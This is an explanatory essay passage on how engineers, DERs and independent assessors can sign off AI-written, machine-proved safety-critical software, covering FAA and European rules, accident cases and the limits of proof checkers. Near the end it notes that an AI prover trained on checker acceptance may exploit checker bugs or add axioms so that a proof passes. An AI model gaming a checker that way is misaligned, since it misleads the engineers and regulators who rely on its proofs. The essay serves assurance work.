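The FAA has drafted a stricter revision of its *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook*, Order 8110.37G, under which a DER "must completely review all pertinent data" before making or recommending a finding. An FAA engineer may do anything from a cursory review to a complete evaluation, depending on the manufacturer's experience and internal processes and the agency's confidence in the manufacturer and the DERs. The draft expressly bars DERs from using these factors.

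The draft has placeholders for its dates and would cancel the 2017 order once an FAA director signed it. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026. One would expect an empty list whether the agency had signed the draft, dropped it or withdrawn it for revision, so a DER who needs to know which version binds her should ask her FAA office.

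Read literally, the draft would not let Marian approve the code by reading every tenth module and inferring that the rest were as good. She also could not skip the proof because the same AI system had already produced forty sound ones. That would mean relying on the system's record, and the draft leaves such judgments to the FAA.

Assuming an engineer reads 100 lines an hour, the code would take 120 hours to read and the proof 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks. Ten engineers could split the proof and finish in a week and a half, but each would understand only a tenth of it, and Marian would be relying on their understanding when signing.

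Whether a DER can honestly sign depends largely on which data are pertinent. If only the documents listed on the form count, Marian could list the proof checker's short report, leave out the proof, and completely review the listed documents in an afternoon. She would comply with the wording but might still not know what the theorem meant. If everything that supports her finding counts, the proof is pertinent and few DERs could honestly sign.

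A reasonable middle position would be for Marian to read the specification, the theorem, its assumptions and all the code, rerun the checker, and rely on it to check the individual steps of the proof. She probably treats a computer-generated stress report similarly, studying the inputs, method and results without repeating every multiplication. Neither version of the handbook clearly permits this for a proof, so she would be wise to get the FAA's agreement in writing before the project starts.

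### New technology goes to the FAA first

Marian may never have to decide, because a manufacturer that proposes to use new or unproven technology must first settle with the FAA office managing the project whether a DER should make the finding. The FAA also tells DERs to consult it when they have questions about how a rule applies to new or unconventional processes. The manufacturer would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that the overspeed software contains no new technology because it is ordinary code running on an ordinary processor and only the way of writing it is new. In its roadmap, the FAA also planned a policy statement telling manufacturers to disclose AI used in their systems or in developing documents. It expected to be directly involved in AI projects because they are novel or unusual.

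When deciding whether to delegate, the FAA considers the effect on safety, the political sensitivity of the task, and how much its own staff and the proposed DER know. It usually approves plans for testing novel techniques itself. For the overspeed software, it could make the whole finding itself, or approve the specification and the proof and leave approval of the test reports to Marian.

If the FAA made the finding itself, one of its engineers would face the same 60,000 lines, and she might have no more experience with machine-checked proofs than Marian. But the FAA engineer could choose how much to review, and she would have federal protection when answering for the decision, which a DER lacks as a private individual. The hardest cases would then go to signers with less duty to review and less personal exposure than a DER.

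This would not necessarily be worse for passengers. The FAA can consult its chief scientists, policy staff and senior specialists, and it can decide in advance what evidence it will accept. The roadmap describes project-specific issue papers in which the agency and a manufacturer work out criteria for a new use of AI. An issue paper for the overspeed software could specify whether an engineer must read the proof and which proof checkers the FAA trusts. A DER cannot settle either question because she cannot set policy.

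### Regulators on AI-written code

Under the FAA's roadmap, companies are responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". A manufacturer could not excuse a fault in the overspeed software by blaming the AI system that wrote it.

The roadmap offers much less guidance on judging the code. Most of it concerns AI that runs on the aircraft, such as a neural network that interprets images. Nobody can trace the thousands of numerical weights in such a network to individual requirements, so the usual methods of software assurance do not work. But an engineer can read AI-written overspeed code and trace each function to a clause of the specification, just as she would if a person had written it.

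The FAA gave one paragraph to large language models as software developers. It thought they might develop software, test it and trace its requirements with more assurance than people working by hand, but might also invent material or fail to meet some criteria. It made this a high priority for research. It also scheduled drafts of the policy on disclosure and of a memo on machine learning in the development of airborne systems for the last quarter of 2024, and planned position papers on particular uses for early 2026. A manufacturer could not certify anything by citing these plans.

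A different idea in the roadmap suits AI-written, AI-proved software better. The FAA and NASA are studying Overarching Properties as another way to assure systems that conventional methods do not fit. The properties are intent, correctness and innocuity. Roughly, the developers must have defined the right behaviour, the system must behave as defined, and anything extra in it must do no unacceptable harm. For the overspeed software, a machine-checked proof would be strong evidence of correctness. The wrong speed limit would be a failure of intent. If the code also wrote a log that slowly filled the controller's memory, that would be a failure of innocuity, and the proof would catch it only if the specification or the proof's assumptions covered memory use.

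The FAA also encourages companies to use AI first in systems whose failure would do little harm, and to move to more critical ones as they gain experience. This advice concerns AI on board the aircraft, but a manufacturer could sensibly apply it to AI-written code, for example by starting with software for a cabin reading light rather than software that stops a rotor from breaking up.

European rules are also developing mainly around AI in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, and public comments closed the following March. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal will apply the standards to specific areas of aviation. Rules for a system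 that advises a pilot would be an odd fit for an AI system that writes conventional code at the manufacturer's office, though that system might be said to assist its programmers. EASA's conference in Cologne featured Xcert AI, a tool that helps engineers work through certification requirements, so an engineer may soon use AI to check the compliance of AI-written code.

The US defence department has addressed AI-written code much more directly. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports on an instruction that took effect on 8 September. The instruction treats AI-generated code as unverified input and keeps developers fully accountable for it. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and the code must undergo the same or similarly rigorous review as manually written code. Teams must also record which models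 and versions they used to generate or test software. These rules do not apply to civil aircraft, but they would give Marian a human reviewer to question and a record of what wrote the code. They would also require somebody to read the 12,000 lines even though a checker had accepted the proof.

### From individuals to authorized organizations

Individual DERs may become less common. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorizes an organization to perform certification functions on its behalf. The FAA issued a new version of its *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), Order 8100.15C, on 1 October 2025. According to the FAA's Federal Register announcement, the order implements parts of a 2020 aircraft certification law and takes a systems-based approach to oversight. *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), from the aviation trade association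 NATA, adds that the order will eventually reduce the number of designees in favour of ODAs. It quotes the explanation that the FAA finds it more efficient to manage organizations than many individuals.

People inside these organizations still make the findings. The FAA calls them unit members, and they can record a finding on a different form, 8100-9. A DER may also be a unit member, but the two roles are separate. The FAA may let selected organizations issue type certificates, a power it never gives to an individual.

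An organization has an advantage over a consultant DER with AI-written software because it can employ one person who understands turbines, another who reads formal specifications and a third who knows the proof checker. A consultant would have to find and pay these people herself. According to the FAA's roadmap, a modern aircraft is far too complex for one person to read and recall every aspect of its design. Overseeing a whole system would also let FAA staff examine how a company uses AI across all its projects, which they could not learn from one DER's form.

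But an ODA unit can belong to the manufacturer whose work it approves. The FAA stopped Boeing's unit from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes (FAA, 2026). Sharing the work also makes it harder to establish who understood what. In a unit of specialists, the turbine expert could assume that the proof covered broken sensors while the proof expert assumed that the turbine expert had dealt with them, a misunderstanding like the one at the Hyatt Regency.

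## Independent safety assessors

An independent safety assessor (ISA) gives a signed opinion on the developers' safety argument, and the developers remain responsible for the system. She works outside the development team so that her judgement does not depend on the product's success. A manufacturer's certification unit may know the product well, but it is part of the company that wants to sell it.

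An independent safety assessor judges whether the safety requirements are right for the planned use and whether the system satisfies them, according to the ISA Working Group's *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), a guide from a British committee supported by four engineering societies. An assessor who looked only at the overspeed proof would not check whether 3,600 revolutions per minute is a safe limit.

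### From safety case to signed report

The assessor's main document is the safety case, which sets out the developers' safety argument and the evidence for it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition from Def Stan 00-56, a UK defence standard, that ties each argument to one use and setting. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and the offshore oil industry and the railways later did the same after their own disasters. Regulators set the safety goals and left developers to work out how to meet them. Because each developer writes its own argument, nobody can check it against a standard list of answers.

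*Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body in Regulation (EU) N°402/2013* (Jovicic, 2022) describes how assessors work on European railways. A company that plans a significant change to the railway must assess the risks and appoint an assessment body, which can be one person, to check its work. The assessor first reads the system definition, the project plans, the safety and quality procedures, and a description of people's roles and competence. She then plans her assessment around the risks she considers most serious, regardless of the company's view of them. She need not share the details of this plan, because the company might then concentrate on the parts she intends to examine.

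Next she checks whether the plans are sound and whether people followed them. She reviews documents, watches people work, interviews staff and checks their competence. She doesn't have to look at everything, but the FAA's draft handbook would require a DER to review all pertinent data completely. For the worst risks, she follows a "vertical slice" from one end of the process to the other. In the overspeed example, a slice might start with the hazard of a broken speed sensor, then follow it through the requirement that deals with it, the code, the proof and test records, and the instructions for maintenance staff.

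Finally, she issues a report that gives the scope and limits of her assessment, any unresolved problems, any conditions for safe use, and her judgement on whether the company managed the risks properly and whether the change can meet its safety requirements. The company then declares in writing that it has controlled all the identified hazards. It may reject some of her conclusions if it justifies and documents its reasons. A national safety authority cannot demand further checks unless it can show a substantial safety risk, so a favorable report carries a lot of weight, although it is not itself an approval.

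The assessor may point out a gap but may not say how to fill it. According to Jovicic, advising on the choice of a design option, a technology or a specific safeguard could compromise the assessor's independence, since she would later have to judge her own idea. Ruth, the licensed engineer, strengthened her claim to responsible charge by deciding what the overspeed software should do when its sensors disagree, but making the same decision would have disqualified an assessor.

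### Independence and competence in different industries

Some industries require an assessor by law or by standard, while others only recommend one.

| Field | Rule or standard | Is an assessor required? | Independence and competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU railways | Regulation 402/2013 | Yes, for significant changes | Separate from design, risk assessment, manufacture, operation and maintenance; accredited or officially recognised |
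| Railway signalling | EN 50128 and EN 50129 | Yes | Both standards set requirements, but the assessor need not prove that she meets them |
| Industrial control systems | IEC 61508 | Yes | A person, department or organisation, usually more independent for more critical systems |
| UK defence | Def Stan 00-56 | Recommended | The buyer selects the assessor and defines the work |
| Cars | MISRA guidelines | Recommended | An assessor or auditor who acts for the end customer |

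IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems. It ties the assessor's degree of independence to the safety integrity level, a rating of how dependable a safety function must be. The ISA Working Group notes that the standard gives much less guidance on how deeply the assessor should look. Carmakers wrote their own standard, ISO 26262, because they concluded that IEC 61508 did not suit vehicles. In defence, DE&S's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Auditor Services* (2016), a bulletin from the UK Ministry of Defence's procurement body, announced advice on choosing auditors, setting the scope of their work at each project stage and judging what they produce.

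Two kinds of railway assessor have similar duties but different accreditation requirements. EN 50126-2 covers the independence of roles, according to the Estonian standards body EVS (2017), and the related signalling standards call for an independent assessor. Those standards do not require the assessor to be accredited, so a client may have no evidence of the assessor's competence beyond the assessor's own claim. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Guidance on the independent assessment of CCS ICs* (2022) explains that, for the European train control system, an accredited or officially recognised body must do the assessment.

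That body needs competence in the technology, in risk assessment and in auditing management systems. One person will seldom have enough for a complex system, so the ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) allows a team led by one person, typically a Chartered Engineer. The team should justify its competence and independence in writing. For the overspeed software, it would need to understand train traction, formal specifications and how AI systems go wrong.

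Few people know all of this, and many of those who do may work for the manufacturer or the company that supplies the AI. European railway rules already allow for such shortages by letting an in-house expert act as assessor if she is separate from the project and can show that she is impartial. Jovicic writes that technical competence may matter more than full independence when outside experts are lacking. This is sensible, since an independent assessor who can't read the specification is of little use, but it also gives manufacturers an easy argument for appointing their own employees.

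### Contract, negligence and accreditation

An assessor is accountable first to her client, who can claim for breach of contract if she does less than she agreed to. But the ISA Working Group's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Assessors* warns that safety may suffer if the contract itself does not permit an adequate assessment.

A passenger injured by the software has no contract with the assessor, so he would have to sue her for negligence. He would have to persuade a court that she owed him a duty of care, that she worked carelessly and that her carelessness contributed to his injury. Courts in different countries may disagree about the duty, because the manufacturer made the product and the assessor only gave an opinion. If a sensor failed, she would have a better defence if her report had stated that she did not examine the sensors.

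An accredited assessor can also have her accreditation restricted, suspended or withdrawn if a safety authority finds a problem with her work and complains to the body that accredited her. If she uses subcontractors, she remains responsible for their part of the assessment. She would presumably be at least as responsible for work done by an AI tool.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, fuel met a hot ignition source in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire protection.

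BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an inquiry that reported in October 2009. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes his verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and "missed the key dangers". He criticised all three organisations and ten named individuals.

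Haddon-Cave's findings about the project team, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, are a warning to anyone who relies on an independent signature. The team had a relatively junior person manage the work without adequate supervision. It failed to read BAE Systems' reports carefully or otherwise check the company's work. It also failed "properly to appoint an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the Nimrod Safety Case". QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser, so an outsider who saw its name could easily have assumed that the audit was in hand.

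Haddon-Cave also attacked what he called paper safety. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, he wanted safety cases to be, among other things, succinct, easy to understand and light on documents. In *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The ISA Working Group later revised its code of practice in light of his report.

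AI makes paper safety much cheaper to produce. BAE Systems had to pay people to write its reports, but a manufacturer could ask an AI system for a fluent 1,000-page safety case for the overspeed software, with every hazard numbered, and have it the same day. An assessor could reasonably refuse to start until the manufacturer had shortened the argument and its own managers had read it.

A better-written safety case might still not prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases are effective in regulation, and that people adopt them largely because they seem sensible.

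### The Florida bridge review

In March 2018 an unfinished pedestrian bridge at Florida International University fell onto eight cars, killing six people and injuring ten. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had miscalculated the load on a joint and the joint's capacity to carry it. An independent peer review by another firm, Louis Berger, had failed to detect the errors.

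FIGG first planned to have another of its own offices do the review, but state rules did not allow that. According to ENR's *Final Collapse Report Details Miami Bridge Team's Failures*, Louis Berger then bid $110,000 for the work, and FIGG negotiated the fee down to $61,000 while maintaining that the scope had not changed. Louis Berger also cut its review time from ten weeks to seven. Its review did not cover the joints where the truss met the deck and canopy, or the stages of construction, when a bridge carries its loads differently.

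The NTSB's vice chairman called the explanation that there was too little money for a fuller review "disingenuous and unconscionable", according to ENR's *NTSB Vice Chairman Slams Design-Construction Team for Miami Bridge Collapse*. Global Construction Review reports that the state had not qualified Louis Berger to do this kind of review.

Louis Berger was a separate company, so it was formally more independent than FIGG's other office would have been, but that independence could not help it find a problem in a joint it never examined. Its contract was with FIGG, as the NTSB noted, so the designer negotiated the price of the check on its own work.

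This pressure on fees is likely to be stronger for AI-written software. Philipp paid about 150 euros in AI model fees for three verified security modules. A manufacturer that has paid a similar sum for its overspeed software will be reluctant to spend hundreds of times as much on an assessor, and may offer her a smaller job, such as confirming that the proof checker accepts the proof. She could do that job perfectly and never learn that the proof assumes working sensors. The European requirement to state an assessment's scope and limits would at least reveal the omission to anyone who read the report.

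### Independence when no person wrote the code

An assessor must normally be someone other than the developer. If an AI system developed the software, this rule excludes no one, and even the person who prompted it could claim to be independent because she wrote none of the code.

The 2024 draft of the revised signalling standard, which CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026) reproduces, has a more useful definition of independence of roles as "freedom from involvement in the same intellectual, commercial or management entity". This definition was presumably written with human teams in mind, but it also works for AI-written software because it covers more than who typed the code.

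The prompter fails this test. She works for the same managers as the rest of the project and has an interest in the software's acceptance. She has probably also influenced the design, since an instruction such as "ignore readings that last less than 50 milliseconds" is a design decision. An assessor should therefore be independent of the prompter and must avoid taking on her role. For example, an assessor can properly report that the specification does not cover disagreeing sensors. If the prompter pastes that finding into the AI system, the system picks a solution and rewrites the code, so the assessor has not designed anything. But if the assessor had written "use the higher of the two readings", that would have become the design within minutes, without an engineer deciding whether to accept it.

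The assessor's connection with the AI model's supplier is easier to overlook. The code of practice warns assessors about conflicts of interest when their own organisation designs or supplies part of the system under assessment. Although an AI model that runs in the manufacturer's office is not part of the train, an assessor's firm that sells access to the model, or depends on its supplier for other business, has a reason not to report that the model regularly mishandles restarts. Such a finding could damage the supplier's sales to every other manufacturer. The assessor should declare the connection in writing, as she would if her firm had supplied the brakes.

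The assessor also has to consider her own tools. If she asks the AI model that wrote the code to check it for errors, the code and the review may contain the same misunderstanding. Engineers call this a common cause failure, in which things that look independent fail for the same reason. Anthropic's practice of having Claude review code that Claude wrote may catch many mistakes, but it would not satisfy an assessor who wanted an intellectually independent opinion. A model from another supplier would be better, but she could not assume it was fully independent, since the two models may have learned from much of the same text.

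Evidence that does not depend on any AI model is safer to rely on. In Philipp's project, an independent SSH program and published test values exposed the errors that the proofs had not covered. For the overspeed software, the assessor could ask for a test on a real motor, with a separate instrument measuring its speed.

### AI-written code under existing standards

Peter Ladkin, a system-safety specialist, wrote in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, that as far as he knew, none of the regimes governing safety-critical software, including the standards for aircraft, cars and industrial plants, made any provision for code generated by a large language model. His quick answer to whether such code could satisfy them was "no". IEC 61508 has more than 50 documentation requirements for software, and he thought that an AI model might generate a claim to have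 met them all, but that no human would take the claim seriously.

This is one expert's opinion from July 2025, before the xv6 verification and Philipp's modules, and it concerns the records more than the code. A standard that makes no provision for AI-written code does not necessarily forbid it. A manufacturer could have people write the plans, analyse the hazards and do the reviews while an AI system wrote the program, which would make Ladkin's objection much weaker. But a manufacturer with an excellent proof and none of the other documents would still be far from compliance.

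The draft of EN 50129 adds requirements on safety-related tools, and a manufacturer might argue that its AI system is one. But an AI system may write a different program each time, so experience with it is weaker evidence about its next use than experience with an ordinary tool. A given version of a compiler, for example, normally produces the same result each time it runs on the same program.

Most research on assurance and AI concerns AI that runs as part of the machine, as in a self-driving car. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that conventional assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and that this is infeasible for machine learning. The overspeed code is an ordinary, readable program, so an assessor can insist that somebody at the manufacturer understand it and need not accept the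 inherent opacity of AI as an excuse.

Bloomfield and Rushby also explain why she cannot rely on testing alone. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is about even. If there are already good grounds for 95% confidence that it contains no dangerous faults, then after the same *n* hours it is likely to run for another 10*n* hours without failing. Suppose the manufacturer wants confidence that the overspeed software will not fail in its first 100,000 hours in service. With the prior confidence, the manufacturer would need 10,000 hours of testing, which ten test rigs could complete in six weeks. Without it, the rigs would have to run for nearly 14 months to establish only an even chance.

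For human-written software, much of the prior confidence comes from evidence that competent people followed a disciplined process. The assessor has less of this indirect evidence when an AI system wrote the code. A proof gives her more direct evidence, but it supports the 95% figure only as far as the specification and assumptions are right. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the assumptions about a system's surroundings among the most difficult and error-prone parts of engineering.

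### The overspeed software on a train

Suppose the overspeed software cuts a train's traction at 150 km/h, and the manufacturer appoints Joan, an accredited assessor from another firm. Under European guidance, she should start as early as possible. The AI system may finish the code overnight, so she needs to start before anyone prompts it, while the engineers are still writing the specification and listing the hazards.

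Joan decides that the worst risk is a train that goes too fast without the software detecting it. She follows that hazard through the package in a vertical slice. The software calculates the train's speed from how fast a wheel turns and a stored diameter of 850 millimetres, which is correct for a worn wheel. When a depot fits new wheels of 920 millimetres, each turn carries the train farther than the software calculates. At a true speed of 160 km/h, the software calculates about 148 km/h and leaves the traction on. The proof is still valid because it assumes that the stored diameter is correct.

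The rules for European train control require manufacturers to specify what staff should check after maintenance on other equipment that affects the control system, and give a change in wheel diameter as an example. Joan can report that nothing ensures the software receives the new diameter, but she is not allowed to tell the manufacturer to add a screen where depot staff enter it.

The manufacturer cannot make the train operator responsible for updating the diameter just by writing it down. Jovicic explains that a company may transfer a hazard only to someone who can control it and who agrees in writing. Joan can ask to see the operator's agreement and list the update in her report as a condition for safe use. She can do the same for the assumption that the speed sensors work. A written agreement like this might have prevented the misunderstanding over the connections at the Hyatt Regency.

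Joan also interviews the prompter, who may not know why the code waits for a second reading after a restart. In that case, Joan should ask the manufacturer to name an engineer who has studied that part of the code and can defend it. If there is none, she has found a weakness in the organisation as well as a gap in the records.

Joan can sample the rest of the code, which is likely to reveal repeated errors but can easily miss an isolated one. Suppose the code consists of 600 functions, or small units, and she examines 60 of them at random. If 30 functions contain the same kind of error, the chance that she misses all of them is only about 4%. If only one function is faulty, the chance that she misses it is 90%. The proof helps here because it covers every function, at least for the properties in the specification. Joan still has to establish what she needs to understand about the proof before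 relying on it in this way.

The manufacturer responds to her findings by having the AI system produce a new version. A human team would probably have changed only a few functions, but the AI system may have rewritten all 600, in which case her sample came from code that is no longer in the program. She can ask the manufacturer to limit the changes and show her each one, or she can draw a new sample. If the manufacturer keeps regenerating the whole program until she stops finding faults, she should record every round in her report, because a clean sample is weaker evidence when it follows five bad ones.

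## What a signer must understand when a machine has checked the proof

Joan, the railway assessor, cannot check a proof by sampling it, as she can with code, because one bad step could make the whole proof worthless. The proof checker examines every step for her. Without it, somebody would have to read the 12,000 lines of overspeed code and work out whether any input could make the program violate a clause of the specification. The checker settles that question for every clause the theorem covers. It does not establish whether the theorem is the right one, whether its assumptions hold on a real machine, or whether the controller runs the program the proof is about.

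Researchers divided the work this way when they verified seL4, the small core of an operating system. *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) quotes a 2009 explanation that the proof takes "7,500 lines of C code out of the equation" and leaves people to examine its assumptions. Even so, Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. A signer with less training would presumably need longer, even without reading the proof.

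Everything the signer still has to inspect belongs to the trusted base. She can inspect it in order, from the theorem to the code that no theorem covers.

### The theorem and its definitions

A signer should read the theorem in the formal wording that the checker accepted, since a summary may describe a different theorem. Some publishers make this fairly easy. When OpenAI released Lean proofs of its ten mathematical results, it included a file listing twelve main theorems, with each one's exact name, location and axioms. The noze company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that anyone checking the translation into Lean has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The manufacturer of the overspeed software could supply the same kind of list.

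AI systems are not yet a dependable check on the statements being proved. In *AI4SLT* (2026), an account of using AI agents to formalize statistical learning theory, several rounds of the AI's own review did not catch three false target statements. The agent kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing more drastic ways to restructure them. Eventually a person constructed counterexamples showing that the statements were false. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every target statement before anyone tries to prove it.

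A true but useless theorem is easier to miss than a false one because it can still be proved, and the fault is often in a definition. Suppose the conclusion of the overspeed theorem is that the software "trips". If the specification defines a trip as setting a variable to true, and no code connects that variable to the shutdown signal, the theorem holds but the machine keeps running. The signer therefore has to look up each term in the theorem, then the terms in its definition, until she reaches something she can compare with the machine.

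Punctuation can change the meaning too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code generation in Lean, lists 80 findings of errors in specifications that were supposed to be the correct reference. Several came from missing parentheses. One specification demanded that a sum be odd and even at once, and so ruled nothing out. Another accepted a program that always returned −1. The same thing could happen in a line of the overspeed specification such as

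*valid* ∧ *trip* ↔ *r* > 3,300.

Here ∧ means "and", ↔ means "exactly when", and *r* is the speed reading. An engineer might intend that the output is always valid, and that the software trips exactly when the reading exceeds 3,300. But Lean groups *valid* ∧ *trip* first, so the software could trip at 1,000 revolutions per minute without violating the specification, as long as it marked its output invalid.

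### Two overspeed theorems

Suppose the software reads the speed every 10 milliseconds, and let *r*ₖ be reading number *k*, in revolutions per minute. The manufacturer offers this theorem:

For every *k*, if *r*ₖ, *r*ₖ₊₁ and *r*ₖ₊₂ are all greater than 3,300, then the software trips within 50 milliseconds of reading *k* + 2.

The theorem is true of the AI system's code, and the checker accepts the proof. But if the sensor fails and reads zero while the machine runs at 4,000, every *r*ₖ is 0 and the condition after "if" is never satisfied. The theorem then requires nothing of the software, which never trips. The same happens if a loose wire turns every third reading into a zero, because the readings are then 4,000, 4,000, 0, 4,000, 4,000, 0 and so on, and there are never three in a row above the limit.

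The trouble is that the true speed does not appear anywhere in the theorem. If *v*ₖ is the true speed at the moment of reading *k*, the engineers can add the assumption

|*r*ₖ − *v*ₖ| ≤ 20, for every *k*.

It now follows that if the rotor's true speed exceeds 3,320 at three successive readings, the software trips within 50 milliseconds of the third. This is a claim about the rotor, and it depends on an assumption about the sensor that a signer can see and question. Somebody has to provide a sensor good enough to make the assumption true, or specify what the software does when the sensor breaks.

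Assumptions can also be impossible to satisfy. Imagine that an engineer wants to exclude nonsensical readings, and tells the AI system to assume that every reading lies in the machine's normal range, from 0 to 3,200. The theorem becomes:

For every *k*, if all readings are between 0 and 3,200, and *r*ₖ, *r*ₖ₊₁ and *r*ₖ₊₂ are all greater than 3,300, then the software trips within 50 milliseconds of reading *k* + 2.

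No reading can be at most 3,200 and also greater than 3,300. The conditions are never met, so the theorem is true whatever the software does, even if the program is empty. The AI system could use the same conditions to prove that the software trips within one millisecond, or that it never trips at all, and a checker would be right to accept both proofs.

A signer who isn't a logician can detect contradictory conditions by asking for one concrete example that satisfies them all. Three readings of 3,400 satisfy the conditions of the first theorem, and she can feed them to the software and watch it trip. Nobody can produce an example for the second theorem. She can also have the AI system try to prove, from the same conditions, that the software never trips. If the AI system succeeds, either the conditions contradict each other or the software is broken.

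The example shows only that the assumptions don't contradict each other. It's easy to write down sensor readings within 20 revolutions per minute of the true speed, but the assumption that readings stay that close will be false when the sensor breaks. The signer has to check each assumption against the equipment, or find somebody who can.

Some assumptions never appear in the theorem because they are part of the mathematical model of the hardware. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of a model in which a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. An attack called row-hammer changes memory cells without writing to them. The attack affects the real computer, even though it doesn't refute any proof that uses the model. They also examined a model of an ARM processor, about 7,000 lines long. Where the processor's manual leaves a value unknown and free to vary, the model uses one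 fixed constant. They judged this harmless for the theorems that the model's users had proved, but someone could use the model to prove the false claim that the value never changes.

The ARM model also leaves out time, which would matter a great deal for the overspeed software. A model that covers only registers and memory cannot support a promise about 50 milliseconds. The theorem might instead be about five passes through the program's main loop, and assume that each pass takes at most 10 milliseconds. A signer should find out where any such timing figure comes from and who measured it.

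### Gaps, axioms and the checker

People who write proofs often leave gaps to fill later. In Lean they mark a gap with the word "sorry", and in Coq, an older proof assistant, they can end an unfinished proof with "Admitted". They can also add axioms, statements the checker accepts without proof. Mathematicians need some axioms, but an AI system that added "the software always trips in time" as an axiom could prove the main theorem in one line. Both proof assistants have a command that lists every unproved statement a theorem depends on. The signer, or a specialist working for her, should run it and ask for a justification of each item.

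On-screen warnings are weaker evidence. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), one search command in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the ordinary check, and without showing the usual warning about a gap. A separate recheck of the finished proof files is therefore worthwhile.

The checker can also be wrong, even in its kernel, the small core that *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes as the most trusted part of Lean. A soundness bug is a kernel error that lets someone prove a false statement. One such proof is enough to make any statement provable, because everything follows from a contradiction.

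Lean had several soundness bugs in the summer of 2026. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. The disproof had no marked gaps, but it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction three days later and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking an absurdly short proof of that theorem as checked.

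Independent checkers help, but a bogus proof can sometimes pass more than one. According to Lean's release notes (2026), nanoda, a separate checker, did not share the Collatz bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. In another case, Lean's developers reported that nanoda had accepted the same bogus proof as the official kernel, though they believed a third checker would have rejected it.

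These bogus proofs depended on contrived input that an honest mathematician would be unlikely to write by accident. That is less reassuring when an AI system wrote the proof, particularly if its developers trained it by rewarding proofs that the checker accepted, because it may have learned to produce whatever the checker accepts, valid or not. So the signer should record the checker's version, look for known bugs in it, and have the proof rechecked with a patched version and at least one independent checker. A regulator may also require the checker to be formally qualified as a tool.

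### The compiler and the code outside the proof

The overspeed proof is about source code, but the controller executes machine instructions. A compiler translates the source code into those instructions, and an error in the translation could reverse the comparison with 3,300 without affecting the proof. Some researchers have proved theorems about the compiled instructions, which removes this risk. If the manufacturer has not done so, the signer needs tests of the compiled program and evidence about the compiler. She must also confirm that the manufacturer built the installed file from the version it proved, because a proof of revision F may not hold for revision E.

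A proof can also depend on a compiler. Lean users can shorten some proofs with a command called "native_decide", which runs compiled code and accepts the answer. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* explains that this requires trusting the entire compiler as well as the small kernel, and that compiler bugs have led to proofs of contradictions. The command adds an axiom, which appears when the signer prints the list of axioms. She may reasonably ask the manufacturer to prove those steps again without the command.

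Finally, a signer must understand which code no theorem covers. In April 2026 a programmer called kirancodes fuzzed lean-zip, a version of zlib that AI agents had helped to prove correct. Fuzzing means running a program on enormous numbers of generated inputs until something goes wrong. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that kirancodes, with help from Claude, found two bugs, both outside the verified code, in 105 million executions.

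One bug was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. kirancodes explained in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* that the overflow was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that supports Lean programs while they run. The proof had assumed that this code was correct. The other bug let an attacker stop the program from working, and kirancodes traced it to a missing specification. Within the trusted base, the overflow therefore belongs with the code outside the proof, and the second bug belongs with the theorem.

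The missing specification is easy to overlook. A theorem that compressed data can be restored covers the decompressor's behavior only on files that the library's own compressor produced, not on files that an attacker wrote by hand. The fuzzing found no error in the part that the AI agents had proved, which is a point in favor of proof. But someone who relied on the word "verified" could still have had a program that crashed.

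The overspeed controller will also have code outside its proof, such as the start-up routine and the driver that fetches readings from the sensor. If the driver keeps delivering an old reading of 3,000, the proved code will behave exactly as specified while the rotor breaks up. The signer should ask for a list of every component on the controller and the theorem, if any, that covers it. Engineers can then focus their testing on the components that no theorem covers.

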